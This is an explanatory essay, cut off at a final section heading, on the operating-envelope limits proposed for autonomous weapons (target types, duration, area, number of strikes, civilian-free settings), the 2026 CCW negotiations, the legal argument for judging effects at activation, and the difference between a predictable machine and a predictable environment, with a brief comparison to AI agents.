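# Operating-envelope limits and foreseeable environments, from autonomous weapons to AI agents

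## Autonomous weapons and the limits proposed for them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple versions, such as naval contact mines, for more than a century, and diplomats have argued for over a decade about whether newer ones need their own rules. Most of the proposed rules would let a commander activate the weapon only against certain kinds of target, within a certain area, for a certain time and for a certain number of strikes. These limits make up the weapon's operating envelope. They work only in a foreseeable environment, which is one known well enough that a person can predict, before activation, what effects the weapon may have there.

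Software developers now face a version of the same problem. An AI agent is a language-model system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a shell or email. Its developers also restrict its tasks and permissions, but many agents work in open environments, such as the public internet, where nobody can list the contents, participants and reactions in advance. The weapons debate is older, and its proposals are more exact.

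### How the weapons work

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes how these weapons work in its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. A person activates the weapon, which then needs no further human decision. Its sensors measure features of the surroundings such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals. The weapon applies force when the readings fit its target profile, a generalized description of the targets in terms of sensor data. The user knows the profile in advance, but not which object will fit it, or exactly when and where.

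Many warships carry a close-in gun as a last defence against missiles. The crew activates it by switching it to automatic mode. The gun then fires at anything its radar detects that fits the target profile, which is an object closing fast on a course that would hit the ship. Its range is short, and an operator can stop it.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area before it dives on a target. Many models fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because an operator picks the target. But the crew of an Israeli Harpy launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it dives on a radar whose emissions match an entry in its stored list. In the terms of the definition, the launch is the activation and the radar signal is the target profile. Hours may pass between launch and strike.

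A mine is the simplest case. Soldiers activate it when they lay and arm it, and its target profile is just a weight on a plate or, at sea, contact with a hull. It may explode years later, after the soldiers have left.

None of these weapons needs artificial intelligence, and the ICRC's definition does not depend on whether a weapon uses it. The definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen, as well as software that only advises a human decision-maker. The gun and the mine differ in how much the user can know, at activation, about what will trigger them.

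### The rules of attack and the list of limits

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has three main rules for attacks. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Under the rule of precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it proves unlawful.

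With an autonomous weapon the user has to apply these rules at activation, to every strike that might follow, and the limits exist to keep the number of possible strikes small enough for that. The ICRC wants states to write five of them into a treaty:

- Types of target: only objects that are military objectives by nature, which are military in themselves whatever their present use. Tanks, warships, missiles and military radars qualify. A hotel full of troops or a bridge about to carry them can be a lawful target today and a civilian object again next week.
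- Duration: how long the weapon stays active, and so how much the scene can change between activation and strike.
- Geographical scope: the area in which anything that fits the profile can trigger a strike.
- Scale, which chiefly means the number of engagements the weapon can carry out before a person decides again.
- Situations of use: only places where civilians and civilian objects are absent.

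The ICRC would also require effective human supervision, with the means to intervene and switch the weapon off in time or, where necessary, a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism. It would ban outright weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people.

According to the ICRC, these limits are close to what armed forces already do. Militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, radars or warships. They use the majority of these weapons only where no civilians are present or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC gives no counts for "majority" or "almost all", and its account of the supervised defensive systems relies on a 2015 working paper. Mines are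 the main exception. Armies have used them far more loosely, and the results led to separate treaties. The ICRC also sees these practices loosening as militaries use AI in targeting, develop swarms, and buy loitering munitions for attack as well as defence.

### Earlier limits on mines and cluster munitions

Delegates to the Hague Peace Conference of 1907 wrote the first limits of this kind, after drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War had continued to sink merchant ships and fishing boats. Under their convention on automatic submarine contact mines, a navy may lay an unanchored mine only if it becomes harmless within an hour of leaving the layer's control. An anchored mine must become harmless once it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. These rules work mainly by limiting how long a weapon stays dangerous, so nobody has to predict which ship it will meet. The convention's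 limit on targets is weaker. It forbids mining an enemy's coast with the sole aim of intercepting commercial shipping, but a navy can nearly always name a second aim.

The 1996 protocol on mines sets numerical limits on both duration and reliability. It is an amended annex to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. At least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must leave no more than one in a thousand working after 120 days. Troops may lay anti-personnel mines without these mechanisms only inside a marked perimeter, which they must monitor and fence to keep civilians out. This requirement is an early form of the limit on situations of use, because excluding civilians makes the surroundings predictable.

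Lawyers disagree about whether an attack with an autonomous weapon starts at activation or only when something triggers a strike. The ICRC argues that it starts at activation, and points out that under the 1996 protocol several rules that normally govern attacks already apply when soldiers lay a mine, before anyone steps on it.

Most states soon decided that limits on anti-personnel mines were not enough, and in 1997 they agreed on a complete ban, though five European states on Russia's border have left that treaty since 2025. The ICRC cites this move from limits to a ban as a precedent for banning the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. The history of mines also shows how limits can fail, since timers and fences protect civilians only where troops set the timers and maintain the fences.

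The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 came nearest to regulating an autonomous weapon in the modern sense. Its parties banned munitions that scatter many small bomblets but left some sensor-guided ones legal. To be exempt, a munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must weigh more than four kilograms, detect and engage a single target object, and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms. Some artillery shells meet these conditions. Their submunitions scan the ground as they fall, and each fires at an object that looks like an armoured vehicle. The parties thus accepted that a submunition would select the object it attacked, provided that it could attack only one and that each munition contained few submunitions.

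### The Red Cross position, the Pentagon directive and the rolling text

In May 2021 the ICRC combined these approaches into a single position, with the two bans and essentially the list of limits above. Unlike the mine protocol, with its figures of 30 days and one in a thousand, the position named duration, area and scale as things to limit but left the values to states. An hour means something different on the open sea than in a town, which is a reason not to set fixed values, but leaving them out also allows a good deal of room for argument over whether a given limit is tight enough.

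The US Department of Defense took a looser approach in Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Under the revised version, a weapon must also complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or refer back to the operator. The commander therefore sets the limits on time and place. The directive exempts some weapons from its special senior-level review, including supervised weapons that defend a fixed site or a crewed vessel against sudden attack by striking incoming objects. Pentagon officials evidently saw supervision, a known location and material targets as signs of lower risk, much as the ICRC did.

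International talks have run mainly under the CCW, whose parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. The group's Dutch chair led that work through repeated revisions of a draft known as the rolling text (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations.

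The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text*, from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), links the limits to foreseeability. States should ensure that those responsible for a weapon's use can have its effects "adequately anticipated and controlled", including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously. The words "including by" make these restrictions a means of ensuring that a person can foresee and control the effects. A weapon that met tight limits but had unpredictable effects would therefore still defeat their purpose.

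Three other measures in the GGE on LAWS text concern the operating envelope. States should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", to make harm to civilians less likely. They should ensure that it can be deactivated in time or can disable itself. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the mission. Without this last measure, the system could change its own envelope, which would then do little to constrain it.

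All of these measures are worded with "should". The only firmer provision, in a separate paragraph, prohibits using a weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires in the circumstances. The text does not ban weapons that target people or restrict use to places without civilians. Even the agreed parts were provisional, because no part would count as having consensus until the whole text did.

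### Geneva, September and November 2026

In July 2026, the chair circulated a draft of the group's final report that did not restrict the weapons' targets to military objectives by nature. Earlier versions had done so, at least as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) read them. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the last session, the ICRC asked delegates to restore the restriction. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but has returned to ordinary service by the time of the strike. The ICRC also urged delegates to keep paragraph 32, which prohibits using weapons whose effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, and the specific measures of human control in paragraph 36.

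The chair cut the text further during the final week. On 3 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he removed a paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations would not accept "shall" there, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He also softened a passage from December, when the group had wanted states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". The chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so he changed the wording to ask only that it be possible.

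The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. Its definition covers any set of weapons and technical components "operating together" that can find, choose and strike a target with deadly effect without a human operator stepping in. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts that the change is harmless. In a military network, one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the combination can differ from one strike to the next. Sari argues that the combination that counts as the weapon "cannot necessarily be determined in advance". If commanders don't know which components make up the weapon, they will struggle to say what it will respond to.

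On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained how the definition applies to target profiles. If military personnel have themselves identified a particular formation, they have already chosen a specific group of targets. If they have named only a category, and the system determines which objects within it to engage, the weapon still falls within the definition.

The prohibition in the December wording on foreseeability seems to have survived better than the list of limits. Paragraph 32 was still in the text on the last day. In the same United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate counted it among the paragraphs worded as "must" and said for the record that Turkey took these to reflect only existing obligations. The delegate also read paragraph 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorized, so some rule on mission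 parameters had survived too.

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the adopted report to diplomats the following week. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". He also mentioned measures for exercising control and human judgement, but did not name them. The word "anticipated" therefore survived in the requirement about understanding, but it is less certain that "controlled" did. Neither his summary nor Turkey's statement shows whether the adopted text includes the phrase "adequately anticipated and controlled", or whether the restrictions on target, duration, area and number still follow it.

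Austria's delegate told the same United Nations meeting that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. By then, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that backed the elements as a basis for negotiations.

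The decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account openly sympathetic to a treaty, reports that early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on press accounts, reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. At around two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen still contained "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and Løvold writes that both were gone by half past three.

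The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, and Stanciuc notes that the resulting rules could be binding or optional. A group of government experts will report back in 2028.

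## Why the user must be able to judge effects in advance

The experts will not report until 2028, but the ICRC bases its case for limits mainly on existing law. It relies chiefly on Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that sets out the rules of attack for wars between states. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards the relevant rules as customary law too, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The ICRC concludes from these rules that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful.

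### The argument from advance judgement

States and armed groups are abstract entities, so the rules of war take effect only through what people decide and do. Article 57 of the protocol therefore addresses several of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC accepts that a machine may carry out technical tasks, such as measuring a radar signal. But a person must determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on, and remains accountable for both judgments.

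This also matters in practice because acts that look alike can differ in law. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps protection from attack, but one who steals them for the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder it and fire.

An autonomous weapon puts time and distance between the human judgement and the strike. A pilot who bombs a bridge at noon knows which bridge it is and can look for people on it. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, and so cannot know who will be nearby.

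The ICRC concludes that the user must make this judgement when activating the weapon, because no human decision follows. The user cannot tell which of the possible strikes will happen, so the judgement has to cover all of them, whatever the trigger, across the whole area and for the whole period. It also has to allow for changes in circumstances between activation and strike, but only those that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable.

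That last qualification means the user need not imagine every freak event, but the standard is still strict. For example, the ICRC says it would be an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon set to attack troop carriers in a place where the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. It would also be indiscriminate to activate the weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. On this view, a commander who activates it without knowing this breaks the rule even if the weapon happens to hit only enemy vehicles.

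Nobody can judge every possible strike if there are too many of them. Suppose ten vehicles that might fit the profile pass through an area. A weapon that can strike once could hit any of the ten. If it can strike three times, it could destroy any of 120 sets of three, and each vehicle may have moved by the time the weapon reaches it. The last step in the argument is therefore that the user can make the assessment only if strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of outcomes small.

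### What each limit contributes

Limiting the types of target keeps the target's legal status stable. Under Article 52 of the protocol, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. An object that qualifies by use, such as a bus temporarily carrying troops, can lose that status before the strike, which is much less likely for a tank or a warship. An object that qualifies by purpose is even harder for a machine to recognise, because its status depends on what the enemy intends to do with it.

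Objects that are military by nature are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. A merchant ship is unlikely to match a submarine's sonar signature, but a weapon that targets the utility trucks used by enemy soldiers may well hit similar trucks full of people fleeing. This matters for Article 51(4), which prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and means of attack that cannot be so directed or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC claims only that this limit on targets lowers the risk. Attacking an abandoned tank far behind the front may offer no military advantage, and attacking a tank beside a clinic is lawful only if the harm to the clinic would not be excessive.

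A short activation keeps the user's information current. Article 57 requires attackers to verify their targets, and they need current information to do so. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites the British military manual's example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere. A commander who activates a weapon for ten minutes can rely largely on what scouts have just seen, but one who activates it for two days has to forecast how the situation will change.

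A small area can be searched, mapped and, if necessary, fenced. It also confines the weapon's effects in space, which is part of what Article 51(4) requires. Area and duration interact because a survey of a large area may be out of date before it is finished. The ICRC expects changes to be more likely and larger as area and duration increase, and more so near towns.

The number of strikes matters most for proportionality, the rule in Article 51(5)(b). Expected harm includes indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power, and in the ICRC's view reasonably foreseeable harm counts no matter how delayed or distant it is. The combined effect of several strikes can be hard to foresee when each is assessed separately. For example, two strikes on a road network might leave one route to the hospital open, and a third might close it.

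A user cannot always offset the harm from one strike with the gain from another. Some states insist on weighing military advantage across an attack as a whole, but the ICRC accepts this only for strikes that belong together, such as several strikes on radars in a single air-defence system. Otherwise, the military advantage of each strike has to justify the harm that strike causes.

Excluding civilians from the area removes most of what the user would have to weigh under Article 51(5)(b). Human supervision serves the separate duty in Article 57(2)(b) to call off an attack that proves unlawful. The ICRC's argument is a little awkward here, because it says that people must make the legal judgement at activation but also that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. Its position makes sense if approval at activation is necessary and somebody must also be able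 to withdraw it later. Where nobody can supervise the weapon, the self-destruct mechanism that the ICRC proposes can end an attack but cannot detect that an ambulance has arrived.

### When the attack begins

The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. For a rifle, this makes it clear enough when an attack begins, but an autonomous weapon may circle for hours before any violence occurs. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation. Sari lists later starting points that other lawyers have proposed: when the weapon identifies an object as a potential target, selects it for attack, or releases force.

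If the attack begins when the weapon strikes, the user's judgement at activation seems premature, because the relevant circumstances would be those at the moment of the strike, which the user has not yet seen.

The ICRC has two replies, and neither is conclusive. The first is that people can make the required judgement only before activation, because afterwards the weapon acts without them. This assumes that a person has to make the whole judgement, which some of the ICRC's opponents deny. The second is the precedent of the 1996 mine protocol, which shows that states can apply the rules on attacks to an early act when they want to. But they did so expressly and for one class of weapon, and Sari would not count mines as autonomous weapons, because they react to a stimulus and do not choose between candidate targets.

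Still, a commander would gain little if the attack were held to begin later. Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack, and they must act before it begins, however late that is. Any further judgements the law required at the moment of the strike would be in addition to the one at activation. On the narrowest reading, every firing is a separate attack, and one of the lawyers Sari cites thinks this would essentially rule out autonomous systems. The dispute is therefore about whether judgement in advance is enough, and neither side gives the user a reason to do without it.

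### Choosing a category and verifying a target

A commander who sends a weapon to destroy enemy radars has, in an ordinary sense, already chosen the target. If that is right, the user knows more than the ICRC argues, and the weapon only carries out a human choice.

Sari agrees with part of this. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, staff collect candidate targets, study them, test the intelligence, confirm that each target is lawful, and rank those that remain. Just before an attack, the unit carrying it out confirms that the object in front of it is the one on the list. Selection thus narrows the possible targets gradually, and a person who writes a target profile does much of that narrowing. The weapon does the rest when it finds a particular object and matches it to the profile.

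After setting the target profile, attackers must still verify "the objectives to be attacked" under Article 57(2)(a)(i). Sari takes this to mean the specific objects that the weapon will hit, and finds the same reading in military manuals and court judgments. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets but not whether a detected object is a launcher or a lorry. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that this is the object about to be struck.

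The user of the Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, decides the legal question before launch by listing the hostile radars. The weapon gathers some of the information, checks for a match and selects the individual radar. This involves little separate judgement, because the weapon identifies its target by the hostile signal that defines the category and strikes at once.

Sari contrasts this with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets by their appearance. Normally the pilot assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a freer use, in which such a system searches an area for both air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and tracks one object until impact. The system uses learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so whether it verifies anything depends on how closely those features track the real category. If it adjusts the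 features by itself, it begins to change the legal category that the user set.

Sari concludes that nobody can complete verification when activating the weapon, because it has not yet found an object to verify. The same applies to proportionality, since nobody can weigh the harm around an unknown target. Sari sees three ways to perform these duties later. The weapon can send what it detects to a person who decides, which is slow. It can make the assessments itself, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that present AI cannot handle proportionality. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which would make it much less useful.

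If only people may make legal assessments, as the Red Cross (ICRC) holds, and one of those assessments cannot take place until the weapon has found its target, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari would drop the rule that only people may make the assessments. Article 57 establishes who is responsible for verification, but not what tools they may use. If people can feasibly verify a target better than the machine can, they must normally take part. Where the military disadvantage of involving them would far outweigh the added protection, Sari would let a sufficiently capable machine perform all four tasks.

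The criticism is strong against weapons that classify objects by learned appearance, but weaker against simple ones. A general judgement can settle a particular case in advance. A commander who knows that only enemy radars emit the listed signals in a stretch of desert also knows that anything the Harpy strikes there will be an enemy radar, though not which one. The weapon's match involves no further legal judgement. A lorry mistaken for a rocket launcher is a problem because the commander lacks that kind of general knowledge. So the ICRC's position is most defensible for simple profiles in well-known surroundings, which is roughly what its limits would still allow.

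Under Sari's position, the user must still predict how the machine will perform, as well as what it will encounter. Anyone who leaves verification to a machine must have grounds to believe, before activating it, that it will verify well enough in that place and at that time.

### Blind firing and probabilities

The ICRC uses the term "blind firing" for using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain. If the weapon's design makes this unavoidable, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and every use of it is unlawful. If the weapon is sound but a commander cannot anticipate its effects in particular circumstances, using it in those circumstances is unlawful. The commander has to understand the weapon's sensors and target profile, how it can err, and how it reacts to decoys and jamming. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs, where a crew needs to know whether a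 bomb follows a laser or a satellite signal, because smoke can block the laser and false signals can mislead a satellite receiver.

The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm from a measured error rate, even though an engineer might count that rate as a prediction. Complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that arise from the interaction of many units and that nobody programmed into any one of them. The commander would have only a probability distribution, which would itself depend on what the swarm was expected to encounter. The ICRC has a similar worry about machine learning that continues during an attack, because the weapon may then apply force in ways the user did not foresee.

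If this objection applied to probabilities in general, it would rule out every attack, because attackers never have certainty. Article 51(5)(b) refers to the harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, and Article 57 requires what is feasible. National standards for how sure an attacker must be also vary widely. According to Sari, Norway's manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Under the British manual, attackers must treat a possible civilian as a civilian only if the doubt is substantial. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief and rules out mere speculation.

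Artillery shows why some probabilities are acceptable. Gunners choose the point of aim, and they know from tests how widely shells scatter around it. The scatter is the same whether a bus or a tank is there. With a swarm, the user is also uncertain which object the weapons will attack. That depends on what is in the area, so a rate measured on a test range holds only as far as the battlefield resembles the range.

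A probability can support a judgement in advance if it comes from conditions like those in which the commander will use the weapon. The ICRC goes further and concludes that machine-learning weapons of this kind would likely be indiscriminate by nature. Its reasons apply well to weapons that keep learning after activation and to swarms whose interactions nobody has tested. They apply less clearly to a trained classifier that no longer changes and has a narrow task, because its developers can measure its errors beforehand.

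### Whether existing law is enough

If the ICRC reads the protocol correctly, the law already prohibits most of what the limits are meant to prevent, and a new treaty may seem unnecessary. Russia and the United States, which resisted new binding rules in Geneva, say existing law is enough.

The ICRC concedes that a rigorous legal review of new weapons, which the protocol requires of states, should already impose many of the limits. But it argues that states draw different conclusions from the same rules, and that a treaty would write down a common understanding. Military manuals differ on how to treat doubt, which supports this argument. Someone has to set the level of confidence at which an autonomous weapon strikes, and a level that satisfies one army's manual may be unlawful under another's.

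*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) provides some evidence for both sides. The three work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which surveyed legal writing and consulted states in 2024 and 2025. It found that many disagreements about autonomous weapons are old disagreements about the law of war, which the new weapons make worse. So existing law is less settled than its defenders suggest, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would also struggle to resolve such old disputes. UNIDIR found more interest in agreeing on concrete measures than on a single interpretation of the law.

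Some of the limits also go beyond the rules the ICRC derives them from. The proportionality rule allows civilian harm that is not excessive, but the ICRC would ban any use of autonomous weapons where civilians are present. A bridge that enemy tanks are about to cross can be a lawful target, but under the ICRC's limits an autonomous weapon could not attack it. Opponents can therefore fairly say that these would be new restrictions. The best argument for the restrictions is that a commander activating a weapon often lacks the facts for a finer judgement, and that others can more easily check afterwards whether civilians were in the area than reconstruct what the commander expected.

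### A convoy at a canal bridge

UNIDIR's compendium offers scenarios for testing the argument. In one, two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, are at war, and Alpha wants to destroy a Beta supply convoy. The convoy is moving in poor light through farmland with villages, canals and narrow roads. Civilians are still driving there despite advice to leave. Alpha's analysts expect two military cargo trucks, two armoured vehicles and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles carries special munitions or air-defence parts, but they do not know which. Alpha plans to attack at a canal bridge, before the convoy reaches a more populated stretch. Its sensors have already lost the convoy at times, and thicker cloud is due within the hour.

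Persi Paoli and colleagues draw no legal conclusions, and they ask users to mark their own additions to a scenario. UNIDIR is therefore not responsible for the limits, figures and assessments that follow.

Suppose Alpha begins with a loose operating envelope. A weapon that can circle and strike repeatedly may attack any vehicle travelling in a column along twenty kilometres of road, up to six times over six hours. The commander could not lawfully activate it, because civilian vehicles are mixed in with the convoy. He or she can reasonably expect some of them to fit the profile, so the attack would be indiscriminate under Article 51(4).

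**Targets.** Alpha now narrows the target profile to armoured vehicles and changes nothing else. Armoured vehicles are military by nature, and civilian cars do not look much like them. Alpha has to leave out the cargo trucks, which may resemble commercial lorries, and the vehicle carrying the munitions, whose status depends on cargo that the sensors cannot see. The commander can now be fairly confident that whatever the weapon selects will be a lawful target, but has given up the most valuable one. The commander also cannot predict what will be next to an armoured vehicle when the weapon strikes, since in six hours the vehicle may well have stopped in a village street.

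Next, Alpha cuts the duration from six hours to ten minutes, starting from a confirmed sighting of the convoy. The weapon will finish before the cloud thickens, and the latest count of civilian traffic will still be roughly right. But a count from one stretch of road is little help in estimating traffic at the other end of a twenty-kilometre area.

**Area.** Alpha then limits the area to the 300 metres of road before the bridge. Observers can watch all of it and note each vehicle that enters. They can also mark the bridge and the canal banks as places to avoid, because damage there could cut off villages or fields long after the attack. But vehicles bunch up where a road narrows, so this stretch may contain more people per metre, and a civilian car may be closer to an armoured vehicle than on the open road.

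**Number of strikes.** The first strike will change the scene. Drivers will stop, get out and run, and some may go to help the injured. A commander who approved six strikes based on the traffic count would be approving the last five on outdated information. If Alpha allows only one strike before a person decides again, the commander can compare the harm around one armoured vehicle with the advantage of destroying it. That advantage is now modest, because the supplies may still get through, so it justifies less harm under Article 51(5)(b).

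These limits cannot replace one another. If Alpha keeps the limits of ten minutes, 300 metres and one strike but puts cargo trucks back into the profile, that strike may still hit a farmer's lorry. Limits on time, area and number of strikes reduce the possible mistakes, but they do not change the legal status of whatever fits the profile.

The ICRC's proposed limit on situations of use would rule out the weapon in this corridor, even with every other limit in place, because civilians use the road. Under existing law, the attack might be lawful if traffic were light and the observers had a clear view, so this is where the proposed limit and the protocol lead to different answers.

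In another scenario in the compendium, Alpha attacks a line of trenches and bunkers in the mountains, on a front of about 500 metres. The nearest settlement is hours away, so there is hardly any civilian harm to weigh. But there is fog, and in one variant Persi Paoli and colleagues place a small medical post with wounded soldiers among the troops. A weapon that targets people in the trenches might kill soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and they are also protected. The absence of civilians does not protect these soldiers, so in this case the limit on situations of use has to be combined with the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people.

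At the bridge, the tight envelope may make an autonomous weapon harder to justify. Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means of attack, which the ICRC reads as sometimes requiring a weapon that leaves the final choice to a person. If Alpha's observers can watch 300 metres of road closely enough to approve every possible strike, they can probably also pick out the armoured vehicle themselves. Alpha would then need a reason to use an autonomous weapon at all, such as jamming that cuts the link to the operator after launch. But jamming, one of the scenario's variables, can also make the convoy appear twice on Alpha's screens. If that happened before launch, the commander would lose much of the information needed to approve the attack.

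## Predictable machines and predictable surroundings

At the canal bridge, cloud or jamming could have made the commander's forecast wrong without changing anything inside the weapon. Predicting what an autonomous weapon will do requires knowing both that the machine responds to the same input in the same way every time and that its surroundings will supply only inputs that somebody expected. People call both "predictability", so an engineer who has shown the first can easily seem to have shown the second.

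### A repeatable machine in an unknown place

A pressure mine responds to weight about as predictably as a machine can, and an engineer can confirm this with repeated bench tests. But the person who buries it cannot predict whether a soldier, a farmer or a cow will step on it three years later.

UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced a 2020 report by Arthur Holland Michel called *The Black Box, Unlocked*, said that nobody had made clear how predictable a military AI system must be to comply with the law, or how to measure this. Holland Michel's report distinguishes predictability (what a system will do) from understandability (why it does it). It also distinguishes technical predictability, meaning that a system performs as it did in tests, from operational predictability, meaning that people can anticipate its individual actions in use. A mine has high technical predictability but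 low operational predictability. It is also very easy to understand, but understanding it doesn't help the person laying it predict who will come along.

*Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), treats predictability as a matter of degree that could in theory be expressed as a probability. For weapons, it means that the expected behaviour occurs "within the task limits for which the system is designed". The designer can promise how the weapon behaves inside those limits, but somebody else has to make sure that the place where it operates stays within them.

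*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, argues that the core problem is that the environment triggers the weapon, so its effects are uncertain even if it works perfectly. Software that has learned from data can add a second source of uncertainty, which the report calls unpredictability by design, because nobody can fully explain or foresee how the software will process an input. The report's standard is that the user should have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the specific place of use. To reach it, the user has to understand the place and how the weapon works, and foresee how the two will interact.

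The two layers need different remedies. A developer can make the machine more predictable by testing its software more thoroughly or by freezing the software so that it stops learning. Neither step helps the user predict who will drive down the road that afternoon.

### Controlling the place as well as the weapon

Limiting a weapon to an area is different from controlling that area, although the same line on a map may be used for both. The limit restricts where the weapon may strike, while control changes what is inside the line. Boulanin and colleagues list control over the environment as a separate type of human control, alongside limits on the weapon and supervision by people. At sea and in the air, a force can declare an exclusion zone, warn civilian ships and aircraft by radio, and enforce the zone. On land, it can put up barriers and signs or broadcast spoken warnings.

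How far this can work depends on the place, and Boulanin and colleagues name four characteristics to check. The first is predictability, which depends on the size of the area, the presence of civilians, and how complex the place is and how it might change during the attack. The second is observability, or how well the user can survey the place beforehand and keep watching it afterwards, which may depend on a communication link. The third is controllability, or whether the user can keep people out. The fourth is whether an adversary can interfere with any of this.

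A remote stretch of sea may be easy to predict but hard to observe, while a user who can see all of a market square through a dozen cameras may still have little idea what it will contain in an hour. Where a place is hard to predict, observe and control, the user has to rely more on supervision and on tight limits on the weapon. But jamming can cut off the supervisor, leaving only the limits set beforehand. In 2019, Boulanin and colleagues tried fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air with a group of experts and found that no single combination of measures suited every situation.

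Supervising the surroundings is also a job in itself. The robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work the same report cites, found that one operator cannot properly watch the weapon's critical functions, its technical condition and the changing scene all at once. Their formula for the number of people needed is

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

where N<sub>v</sub> is the number of vehicles, N<sub>p</sub> is the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. Two armed vehicles with one payload each would need five people. That is a high price for a system that armies often buy to save staff.

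Attempts to control the environment have a poor record when the control has to last, as with the fences around minefields. Boulanin and colleagues also expect difficulty in towns, where a force may be unable to keep civilians out at all. Even when an area has been cleared, the user still has a duty to judge the attack.

### The same limits at sea and in a city

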